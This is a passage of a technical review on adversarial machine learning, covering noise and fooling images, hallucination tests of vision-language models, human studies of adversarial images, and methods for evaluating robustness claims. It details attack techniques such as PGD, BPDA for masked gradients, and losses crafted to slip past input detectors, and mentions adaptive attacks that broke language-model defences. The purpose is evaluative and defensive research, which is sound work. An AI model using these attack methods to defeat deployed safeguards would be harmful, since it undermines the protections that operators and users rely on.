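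Later researchers usually kept their noise within the valid range. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) draws pixel values from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then clips them to between 0 and 1. Clipping sets about 62% of the values to exactly 0 or 1. The resulting images have much harsher contrast than uniform noise, where every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, although both are called random noise.

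Networks that classify small images still give high confidence to noise whose pixel values are within the valid range. When Hein and colleagues tested smoothed noise of this kind, average confidence was 82.5% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, 72.0% for those trained on a collection of photographed house numbers, and 61.4% for those trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. Out-of-range pixel values therefore can't fully explain the results of Goodfellow and colleagues. Confidence also depends on how the noise is generated, even for a single network. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network averaged 91% confidence on Gaussian noise but 83% on uniform noise.

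Noise has one practical advantage over photographs for testing how a classifier handles unfamiliar input, because nobody has to check it for objects the classifier already knows. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 images from each of the common collections that researchers used as "not ImageNet". In one collection of scenes, 59.5% of the images with a clear verdict contained an object from an ImageNet class. The test counted a classifier as wrong when it confidently and correctly recognised those objects. They recommend using synthetic images alongside carefully checked photographs. Many detectors of unfamiliar input struggled with the synthetic images, particularly detectors that did well on natural photographs.

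### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein and colleagues' theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input.

Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line that leaves one can never enter it again. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the score of label $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants of that region. If $k^*$ is the label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its confidence is

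$$p_{k^*} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\left[\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_{k^*} - a_l\right]}}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, every term in the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches 1. Suppose there are ten labels, the constants $a_k$ are equal and the leading label leads every other label by $0.5\alpha$. Its confidence is then 15% at $\alpha = 1$, 94% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.96% at $\alpha = 20$.

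The proof requires that no two labels have identical weights $v_k$ in the region, because the gap between their scores would never grow. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. Dividing the scores by a temperature doesn't prevent high confidence, because a larger $\alpha$ cancels it out. For RBF networks, by contrast, they proved that all $K$ labels get a confidence close to $1/K$ far from the training examples, which is consistent with the 0% error rate that Goodfellow and colleagues measured.

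Since the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, Hein and colleagues took 10,000 uniform noise images for each network and measured the smallest factor $\alpha$ by which they had to multiply each image to get 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. When they clipped the scaled images back to the legal pixel range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of them still got more than 95% confidence.

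These clipped images are valid, but they no longer look much like static. After scaling by a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the picture is mostly white with scattered coloured specks. An accurate description would call them "scaled and clipped noise" rather than "random noise".

Training can change the result within the legal range of pixel values, but the theorem still holds. For the networks that Hein and colleagues trained with searches around noise images, the share of clipped images with more than 95% confidence fell to 0% for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but it was still 50.2% for house numbers. On MNIST the median scaling factor rose to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, so the high confidence that the theorem guarantees lies far outside the legal range.

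### Noise, blank and missing images in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Unlike a classifier with a fixed list of labels, it can reply that the image is blank or shows nothing recognisable. If it describes an object anyway, a softmax over a closed list can't explain the error.

*Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) reports a test that paired Gaussian noise images with questions whose correct answer was "No". LLaVA-1.5 answered 69% of one type of question correctly, but only 15% of questions about visual context and 10% of counterfactual ones. mPLUG-OWL2 did about the same. A single average over the three types would have hidden most of the differences between them.

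The larger recent tests use blank or missing images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 200 questions about pictures they never supplied, such as which type of fracture an X-ray showed. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it described the absent picture without expressing doubt. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave such answers more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of a kind common in evaluations raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

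In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,000 questions with three wrong images: one all black, one from the same field and one from an unrelated field. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, answered as if it could see the evidence for 73.9% of the black images, 37.5% of the same-field images and 23.7% of the unrelated ones. Across ten open models, the rate for all three types combined ranged from 45.0% to 88.2%. Larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL did better, with a combined rate of 28.1% at 72 billion parameters compared with 45.0% at 7 billion.

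The wording of the prompt matters here as much as the noise recipe does with classifiers. On a smaller set of questions, telling the 7-billion-parameter model to answer directly raised its combined rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. The scoring method matters too. Another language model judged the answers, and when Ahmed and colleagues had people label 420 of them, the people confirmed only about 60% of those the judge had called mirages. The published rates are therefore probably too high, though the ranking of the five versions checked stayed the same.

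Training the model to decline reduced its rate of unsupported answers on black pictures to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of valid questions the model declined from 2.6% to 14.8%. A variant of the training supports the same conclusion as the retrained ImageNet network. When Ahmed and colleagues added only black pictures to the ordinary training examples, the model declined every black picture in the test, which would look like complete success if only blank images were tested. But it gave unsupported answers for 91.6% of the wrong pictures, far more than before any training.

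A correct answer is not evidence that a model used the image. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, given no image, described a side view of the lumbar spine and still chose the right answer. When two brain scans were missing, it again described images it had not been given, and this time it answered incorrectly.

All of these tests measure how often a model goes wrong on inputs that nobody optimised against it. They resemble the random noise experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues. A report should not present their error rates beside a model's confidence on static that was optimised against it as if the two measured the same thing.

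### What to report

Readers need enough detail to tell whether the images were found by a search or sampled, and how many of the results the author left out. The table applies this to two of the experiments above.

| What to report | Static-like ImageNet images, Nguyen and colleagues | Noise-based CIFAR-10 images, Galloway and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | AlexNet, as supplied with Caffe | Three large networks, two of them trained to resist small changes |
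| Starting point | Uniform random hue, saturation and brightness | Faint Gaussian noise, random seed 0 |
| Search method | Evolution, keeping the best image for each label | Gradient ascent |
| Steps | 20,000 generations | 100 steps of size 0.01 |
| Number tried | 1,000 labels in each of five runs | Ten labels on each network |
| Targeted or not | All labels at once | One label at a time |
| Crops and preprocessing | Confidence averaged over ten crops of 227 by 227 pixels | Each image rescaled to a standard mean and spread |
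| Choice of images shown | Examples with at least 99.6% confidence | One for every label |
| Spread of confidences | Median 21.59%; at least 99% for 45 labels | 100% for every label |

Every caption should include a sentence on how the images were chosen, because this can differ even within a paper. Nguyen and colleagues show digits from randomly selected runs, which give a fair idea of what the search usually produces. For ImageNet they also show a large panel of patterned images, picked for diversity, with an average confidence of 99.12%. That panel shows how varied the successes can be, but readers can't judge from it how common they are.

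Preprocessing can make the printed picture differ from what the network received. Nguyen and colleagues state that they printed their gradient-made images after subtracting the average ImageNet picture. If the software rescales every image to the same mean and spread, faint and strong noise can look quite different on the page but be nearly identical when they reach the network. The safest course is to publish the exact input as a file along with the preprocessing code.

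If the noise images were not found by a search, the report should replace the search details with the noise distribution, any clipping or smoothing, the number of samples and the threshold for counting an error. Writing only "Gaussian noise" is not enough. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026), a study of vision-language models, gives a good example of a full description. For each original picture, it draws noise with the same mean and standard deviation as the picture in each colour channel. It adds that this removes recognisable objects but may not remove every visual signal. Reports on vision-language models should also give the exact prompt and the rule for judging answers.

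A report on images found by search should include the same network's confidences on the original noise as a baseline. Without it, readers can't tell whether the network assigns high confidence to noise in general or only to the few images the search selected. A caption for one of the static images could read: "Evolutionary search produced this image from uniform noise over 20,000 generations. AlexNet's confidence, averaged over ten crops, is at least 99%. The search reached this level for 45 of 1,000 labels, and the median confidence across labels was 21.59%."

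## Checking what people see in the examples

Calling an image "unrecognisable" or a change "imperceptible" is a claim about what people see, so it needs evidence from people. Often the only evidence is that the author looked at the picture. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" can be made that networks label with near certainty, but they did not test whether people could recognise them. Two groups of psychologists later did, and drew nearly opposite conclusions.

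### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people online for eight experiments. In most of these, participants heard about a machine that labels pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and had to guess its label from a set of options.

The first experiment used 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images. Each appeared with AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images. People picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two later versions made the task harder, one by offering AlexNet's second choice as the alternative ("bagel" or "pretzel" for a golden blob) and one by showing all 48 labels at once. Another version did not mention machines and asked "What is this?", still with 48 labels to choose from. In the next experiment, people saw eight static-like images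 with a word such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and chose the static image that matched best. The last three experiments used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading texture.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalyzed the same data and calculated the share of images on which an average person agreed with the machine.

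| Images and options | People above chance | Mean agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterned, AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterned, 48 labels, guess the machine's | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterned, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static-like, choose one of eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
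| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the experiments with 48 labels. Guessing gives one match in 48 images on average, so anyone with two matches counted as above chance, and so did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people whose answers counted in these two experiments agreed with AlexNet on as many as half the images. Still, the 10% agreement rate is nearly five times the guessing rate. When people had to guess the machine's answer, AlexNet's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images.

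A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, counts only the people whose results would be unlikely by chance. In the first experiment 81% of people passed this test, but in the static experiment only 8.4% did. The static experiment had only eight images, and a person had to match at least five to pass, so the test was strict. A more damaging finding is that most people answered "8" whatever the digit, which is poor evidence that they could tell how the machine had classified the images.

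### How the images and the alternatives change the answer

Dujmović and colleagues also ran five new experiments, with about 200 people in each. In one, they showed people ten of the patterned images and offered four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were drawn at random from the original 48, people agreed with AlexNet on 49.8% of the images. When they picked wrong labels that shared visible features with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. AlexNet labels one of these images, a glowing orange curve, "volcano", and the harder alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People apparently saw something that fitted a volcano, but nothing that favoured a volcano over a lighter. AlexNet was more than 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available.

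Average agreement over ten images also depends heavily on which ten are chosen. Nguyen and colleagues had several images for each label from the same search. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five looked most and least like the labelled object, then tested new groups on the two resulting sets. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) had found in an earlier conference paper, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, that agreement on single patterned images ranged from 5% to 59% when people chose from ten labels.

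People agreed with a digit classifier no more often than chance on static-like images made to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues also made their own static-like images, starting from random pixels and following the gradient until an ImageNet network was more than 99% confident that the image showed a target object. They showed people three of these images at a time, next to photographs of the target object, and asked which one contained it. People did no better than chance overall or on any single image.

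The researchers tested whether images that fool many networks also contain something that people can use. They selected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when they were hard, so selecting for agreement among networks did not yield images that were clearer to people.

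In a signed review published with the article by Dujmović and colleagues, Firestone objected to the hard alternatives. Firestone argued that researchers who choose alternatives by eye use their own human vision to find labels that suit the image, so it is no surprise that other people prefer those labels. Zhou and Firestone had never claimed that people would rank the machine's label first out of 1,000, Firestone wrote, only that the images are not "totally unrecognizable". Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen and colleagues had claimed only that such images can be made, and that Zhou and Firestone had gone well beyond the modest claim in Firestone's review when they wrote of "surprisingly universal agreement".

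Much of this dispute disappears once the claims are separated. Some images that a network labels confidently do mean nothing to people, as the forced-choice results for gradient-made static show. Firestone accepts that result, though he suspects that the eye's limited resolution explains it. The general claim that fooling images mean nothing to people is false, because people preferred the network's label to a random alternative for most of the patterned images in the first experiment. But there is little support for the claim that people see in these images the objects the network labels, since most of the agreement disappears when the alternatives share the same colours and shapes.

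None of the main experiments let people name what they saw without a list. Dujmović and colleagues used free naming only in preparation, asking 20 people for three labels per image to help identify hard alternatives. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could easily identify the targets without options. To claim that people don't recognise a lion in the static, an author should therefore show them the static without a list and ask what, if anything, they see. Offering a list tests whether the static looks more like a lion than like the alternatives. That is closer to the classifier's task, but the answer depends on the list, so the author should print the list and explain how they chose it.

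### When a change is too small to notice

"Imperceptible" can mean that people cannot tell the altered picture from the original, that they still name the altered picture correctly, or that the change does not affect their judgement at all. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind tested the third claim in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023).

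In the first experiment, the researchers briefly showed people pictures with changes of up to 32 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. People made more errors than with the same changes flipped upside down, but changes that large may simply hide part of a picture. The researchers therefore switched to changes of 2 to 16 levels and showed pairs of pictures that stayed on the screen until the participant chose one.

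In the most informative version, both pictures were copies of one photograph, say of a vase. One copy was changed to push networks towards "cat", and the other to push them towards "truck". Participants picked the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always preferred the sharper or less distorted copy would choose the same picture both times and do no better than guessing. With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose the copy changed towards the class they were asked about on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the changes chose that copy on 85.3%.

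An effect of two extra trials in a hundred is tiny, but with 389 participants it was statistically reliable. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary. They also made few errors when naming single altered pictures, even with changes of 16 levels. So the experiments show that such changes have some effect on people, but not that people fail to recognise the picture or would mistake a vase for a cat.

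If an author means that people still name the altered picture correctly, the report should say so and give the share who did. To test a claim that nobody can see the change, researchers should show people the original and the altered copy side by side, in random order, and ask them to pick the altered one. People who are guessing will be right about 50% of the time. Zhou and Firestone point out that some adversarial changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, in which case people and the model receive different inputs, so the test should use the image as the screen displays it.

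### When the change alters the right answer

A robustness test normally assumes that changes within the budget don't alter the correct label. If an attack turns a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, the test will count the right answer, 5, as an error and the wrong answer, 3, as correct. An altered input that no longer fits its original label is an invalid example, and it can make a classifier look either worse or better than it is.

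In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to produce the second kind of mistake, where the model fails to react to a change that matters. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program looked for a similar digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look more like it while staying within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original.

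With a budget of 0.4 per pixel on a 0-to-1 scale, 37% of the program's attempts and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded. All raters agreed on 98% of the unaltered digits, so careless rating cannot explain the difference.

The researchers then tested a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at the same budget. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's examples, as expected from the proof, but matched the raters' labels on only 63% of them. On the handmade examples, it matched the raters on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, and the right answer can change within this budget. Someone made the handmade examples to change the digit, so the 12% is not a typical accuracy.

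Stronger defences tended to match the raters' labels less often. Among the program's successful examples at 0.4, an undefended network matched them on 51%, while a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at that budget matched them on 8%. A classifier that learns to ignore large changes will also ignore some that would change the label people give.

Invalid examples also occur in colour pictures at the common budget of 8/255, about a thirteenth of the 0.4 used on MNIST. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found them on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best classifier labelled 7,371 of 10,000 test images correctly after AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the other 2,629. An image counted as valid if two of these four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so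 with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the classifier.

Without the invalid images, robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000 - 727} = 79.49\%$$

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would average 90.46% on the whole attacked set. This assumes that people would get all 7,371 other images right, which nobody checked. Some of the classifier's successes may also be invalid, in the way Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated. If 500 of them were (an invented number), the corrected accuracy would be 78.3%. The raters were few, belonged to the team and knew the study's purpose. They also made some errors on the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause every failure. The study is good evidence that people fail on some attacked CIFAR-10 images, but weaker evidence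 for the exact share.

Adversarial images probably become more likely to fool people as classifiers improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which such images fooled people more easily when the attacked network had been trained to resist attacks. Changes that mean nothing to people can fool a weak classifier, but an attack on a strong one may have to draw part of another object.

Altered text needs the same check, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris and colleagues examined two leading attacks that replace words with supposed synonyms. The replacements often changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers set stricter limits on the replacements, based on surveys of people, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Raters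 of text should therefore judge whether the original label still fits and whether the sentence still reads as normal English.

### A small human check

A check of a few hundred items is enough to show whether invalid examples matter to a result.

1. **Sample at random.** Draw some attacked inputs that the model got wrong and some that it got right. Picking the clearest examples would defeat the purpose.
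2. **Include controls.** Mix in unaltered inputs from the same test set, and a few items so easy that a wrong answer reveals an inattentive rater.
3. **Blind the raters.** Use people from outside the project. They should not know which items are altered, what the original label was or what the model answered.
4. **Allow "something else" and "can't tell".** Without these options, raters have to guess, and some guesses will match the original label by luck.
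5. **Fix the rule for validity in advance.** For example, an item is valid if at least four of five raters give the original label.
6. **Report agreement between raters, then recompute the error rate** without the invalid items.

Fooling images have no original label, so they need a slightly different check. The controls should be real photographs of the target object and noise that no search has modified. Raters should first name what they see in their own words, and only then choose from a list. Some of the alternatives on the list should be drawn at random, and others from the names that a separate group gave.

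The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier mislabels 4,000 of 10,000 attacked images, an error rate of 40%. Five raters label 200 of the attacked images it got wrong, 200 it got right, and 100 unaltered images as controls.

| | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images in the test set | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Shown to raters | 200 | 200 |
| Valid according to raters | 170 (85%) | 190 (95%) |
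| Estimated valid images in the test set | 3,400 | 5,700 |

The corrected error rate is 3,400 out of 9,100, or 37.4%. Because the raters saw only a sample, this estimate has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points.

To measure agreement, take every pair of raters and count how often they gave the same label. Suppose they did so 82% of the time on the attacked images. Some of that would happen by luck, which Cohen's kappa and similar statistics remove:

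$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With ten equally common labels, $P_e$ is 0.1, so $\kappa$ is 0.72 divided by 0.9, or 0.8. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The unaltered control images show how much of the problem comes from the attack. If 97 of the 100 controls pass the validity rule, about 3% of images are doubtful before the attack, compared with an estimated 9% after it. An author who checked only the classifier's errors would have removed 600 invalid images, missed another 300 among the images it classified correctly, and reported a robust accuracy of 63.8% instead of 62.6%.

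## Testing a claim that a classifier is robust

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran two closely related attacks, each with a budget of 8/255, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.52% clean accuracy. Accuracy was 89.48% under the first attack and 0% under the second. A tester who had run only the first would have reported a robust accuracy 30 points above the best that Croce and Hein confirmed for any classifier in that comparison.

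A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because it may have missed adversarial examples. A robustness report therefore has to give evidence about the attack as well as the classifier.

### How gradient masking stops an attack

Most attacks in this section are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget around an image and repeats one update, often 20 to 1,000 times:

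$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient. PGD moves every value by a step of size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. If this moves a value outside the budget, $\Pi$ brings it back within the budget. A zero or misleading gradient therefore stops the search.

Large scores alone can cause this. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the confidence in the correct label. Its gradient is

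$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose we multiply the lion scores of 4, 1 and 0 by 100. The confidence in "library" becomes about $e^{-300}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer stores it as zero. It does the same for "ostrich" and stores exactly 1 for "lion". Every term of the gradient is then zero, and PGD can't move. Multiplying the scores doesn't change the ranking of the labels for any image, so the adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 network with this problem. An attack using cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while one using a loss that ignores the scale of the scores reduced it to 41.16%.

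*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can mask gradients, and a remedy for each.

The first is a step with no usable gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. Since the compressed picture looks much like the original, the attacker can run the real compression when computing the classifier's output, but assume that compression changes nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

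The second is randomness. If a defence randomly resizes or shifts each picture, the gradient from one run may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. The third is a very long computation, such as a loop that repeatedly cleans up the picture before classifying it. Gradients through such a loop can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged, which makes it possible to skip the loop when computing the gradient.

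### The defences of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within each paper's own threat model, their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. These figures are for the defences alone, although some of the papers also combined theirs with adversarial training.

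Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used it. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and the other kept 15% at half that budget.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers trying adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They broke all thirteen defences they examined, even though most of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks. In most cases, the defended classifier was no more accurate under attack than an ordinary one.

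Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses to cover different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they chose them before knowing the results, and they reported every case. They also contacted all thirteen teams, and the twelve that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

Defences for language models have a similar record: in 2025, adaptive testing defeated twelve of them, although most had originally reported near-zero attack success.

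### Building an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences without new techniques. For each defence, they first read the paper and the source code to look for a reason existing attacks might fail. They then designed an attack around that reason, ran it, and used the results to design the next one. Each final attack was simpler than the adaptive attack in the original paper, and was usually little more than gradient descent with a better loss. When a simple attack fails, the tester can more easily find out why.

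The choice of loss matters most. Tramèr and colleagues ask for a "consistent" loss, one where a higher value always means a stronger attack. Suppose a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious pictures. A loss that measures only whether the classifier is wrong may be highest for a picture that the detector rejects, in which case even a perfect search would fail. One remedy is to take a real picture from another class and search, within the budget, for an altered input that produces similar values in one of the network's inner layers. The detector is then likely to accept the altered input for the same reason it accepts the real picture.

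The tester should attack the whole defence where possible, including any preprocessing, but defeating one or two components of a complicated defence may be enough. A common mistake was to reuse an "adaptive" attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it for the new one.

A weak attack can also damage a defence during training. Many researchers combined their idea with adversarial training and expected the combination to be stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial examples, the classifier has few to learn from.

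### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein aimed more modestly for a test that needs no tuning and catches most overstated robustness claims. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings on each image and counts the classifier as fooled if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a targeted form of a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), and tries nine wrong labels in turn. The basic form of this loss is

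$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the lion scores of 4, 1 and 0, this gives −3/4. For 400, 100 and 0, it gives −300/400, which is the same, so enlarging the scores no longer hides anything.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes the picture at random and keeps the changes that help. It is a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

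Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight. They also found lower robust accuracy for all nine randomised classifiers.

None of the four attacks in AutoAttack was reliable alone. On the classifier where it performed worst, the DLR attack left accuracy almost 12 percentage points higher than the best of the four did. The corresponding gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

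### The 2019 checklist

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for testing robustness claims. The items most useful to a reader compare two results whose correct order is known in advance, so results in the wrong order show a problem with the attack.

| Comparison | What a working attack should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Many gradient steps against one | Succeed more often with many | The search gets stuck, or its step size is wrong |
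| Larger budget against smaller | Succeed more often with the larger | The search can't use the extra freedom |
| White-box against black-box | Succeed at least as often with white-box access | The defence masks gradients |
| Twice as many steps | Succeed about as often as before | The first attack stopped too early |
| Random search within the budget | Find everything that random search finds | The attack misses even easy examples |
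| No limit on the change | Succeed on every image | The tester has applied the attack incorrectly |

A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack, so the white-box attacker should do at least as well. An attacker with no limit on changes can swap in a different picture, so no classifier can be robust to that attacker. A robustness claim can be impossible even with a limit. If each value can change by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, and with ten equally common labels, no classifier can then keep an accuracy above 10%.

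The number of steps an attack needs depends on the case. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but cite one case that needed a million. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries per image. For random search, they suggest trying a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images.

Other checks help to locate a fault. If a defence is random, the tester can fix the random choice and check that the attack then succeeds. If a defence has several parts, the tester can remove the part meant to provide security and attack the rest. If the attack still fails in either case, something unrelated to the defence is probably blocking it. Testers should also try any newly invented attack on a model they know to be weak. Using varied attacks matters more than using many, because running a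 near-copy of PGD after PGD itself adds little.

The checklist opens with the instruction "Do not mindlessly follow this list". Carlini and colleagues note that some of the strongest defences they knew did not satisfy every item, and they expect that some useless defences would pass them all. They included each item because it would have exposed a flaw in some real evaluation, and they expect later flaws to be different.

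The thirteen defences of 2020 support this warning, and three of the four people who broke them had helped write the checklist. Croce and Hein also found that papers trying to follow the checklist could still report incorrect results. Researchers still use both the checklist and AutoAttack. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist's advice as the reason for AutoAttack's popularity and runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images.

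*Auto-ART* (2026), a review with its own testing software, still calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites work showing that TRADES, a well-known form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. It also cites work showing that testers had overstated the robustness of defences that use an image generator to clean each input, because they computed faulty gradients and ran the random cleaning step only once per image.

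### Diagnosing a table of results

These invented results are for a defended classifier tested on 1,000 images. Each figure is the share of images that the classifier mislabels after the attack, including the 10% that it got wrong beforehand.

| Attack | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 10,000 samples | 13% | 16% | not run |
| One gradient step | 36% | 42% | not run |
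| 50 gradient steps | 40% | 38% | 71% |
| 100 gradient steps | 40% | 38% | 71% |
| Black-box attack, 10,000 queries | 46% | 57% | not run |

An author who trusted the 100-step attack would report a robust accuracy of 62% at 8/255. But any change within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so the attacker could reuse the 400 altered images from the smaller budget, and success at the larger budget must be at least 40%. Different random starting points might explain why the attack failed on a few of those images, but with double the budget it should have succeeded on many more.

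The other comparisons also point to a faulty attack. At 8/255, one step works better than 100. The black-box attack outperforms the white-box one by 19 points, and with no limit on perturbation size the gradient attack still fails on 29% of the images. The attack passes two checks, but neither rules out a fault. Doubling the steps changes nothing, which would also happen if the search were stuck. Random search does worse than the gradient attack, which shows only that the gradients carry some information.

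The results show only that robust accuracy at 8/255 is between 0% and 43%. The upper bound comes from the black-box attack, and it would be lower if the gradient attacks had fooled any images that the black-box attack missed.

To find the cause, the author should compute the gradients at images that only the black-box attack fooled. If the gradients are zero, the scores may be too large, and a loss such as DLR may help. If a very small change to the image changes the gradients completely, the author can average them over many nearby points. If part of the defence has no gradient, BPDA may work. The white-box attack is ready when it succeeds at least as often as the black-box one, succeeds more often as the budget grows, and reaches 100% success when the budget is unlimited.

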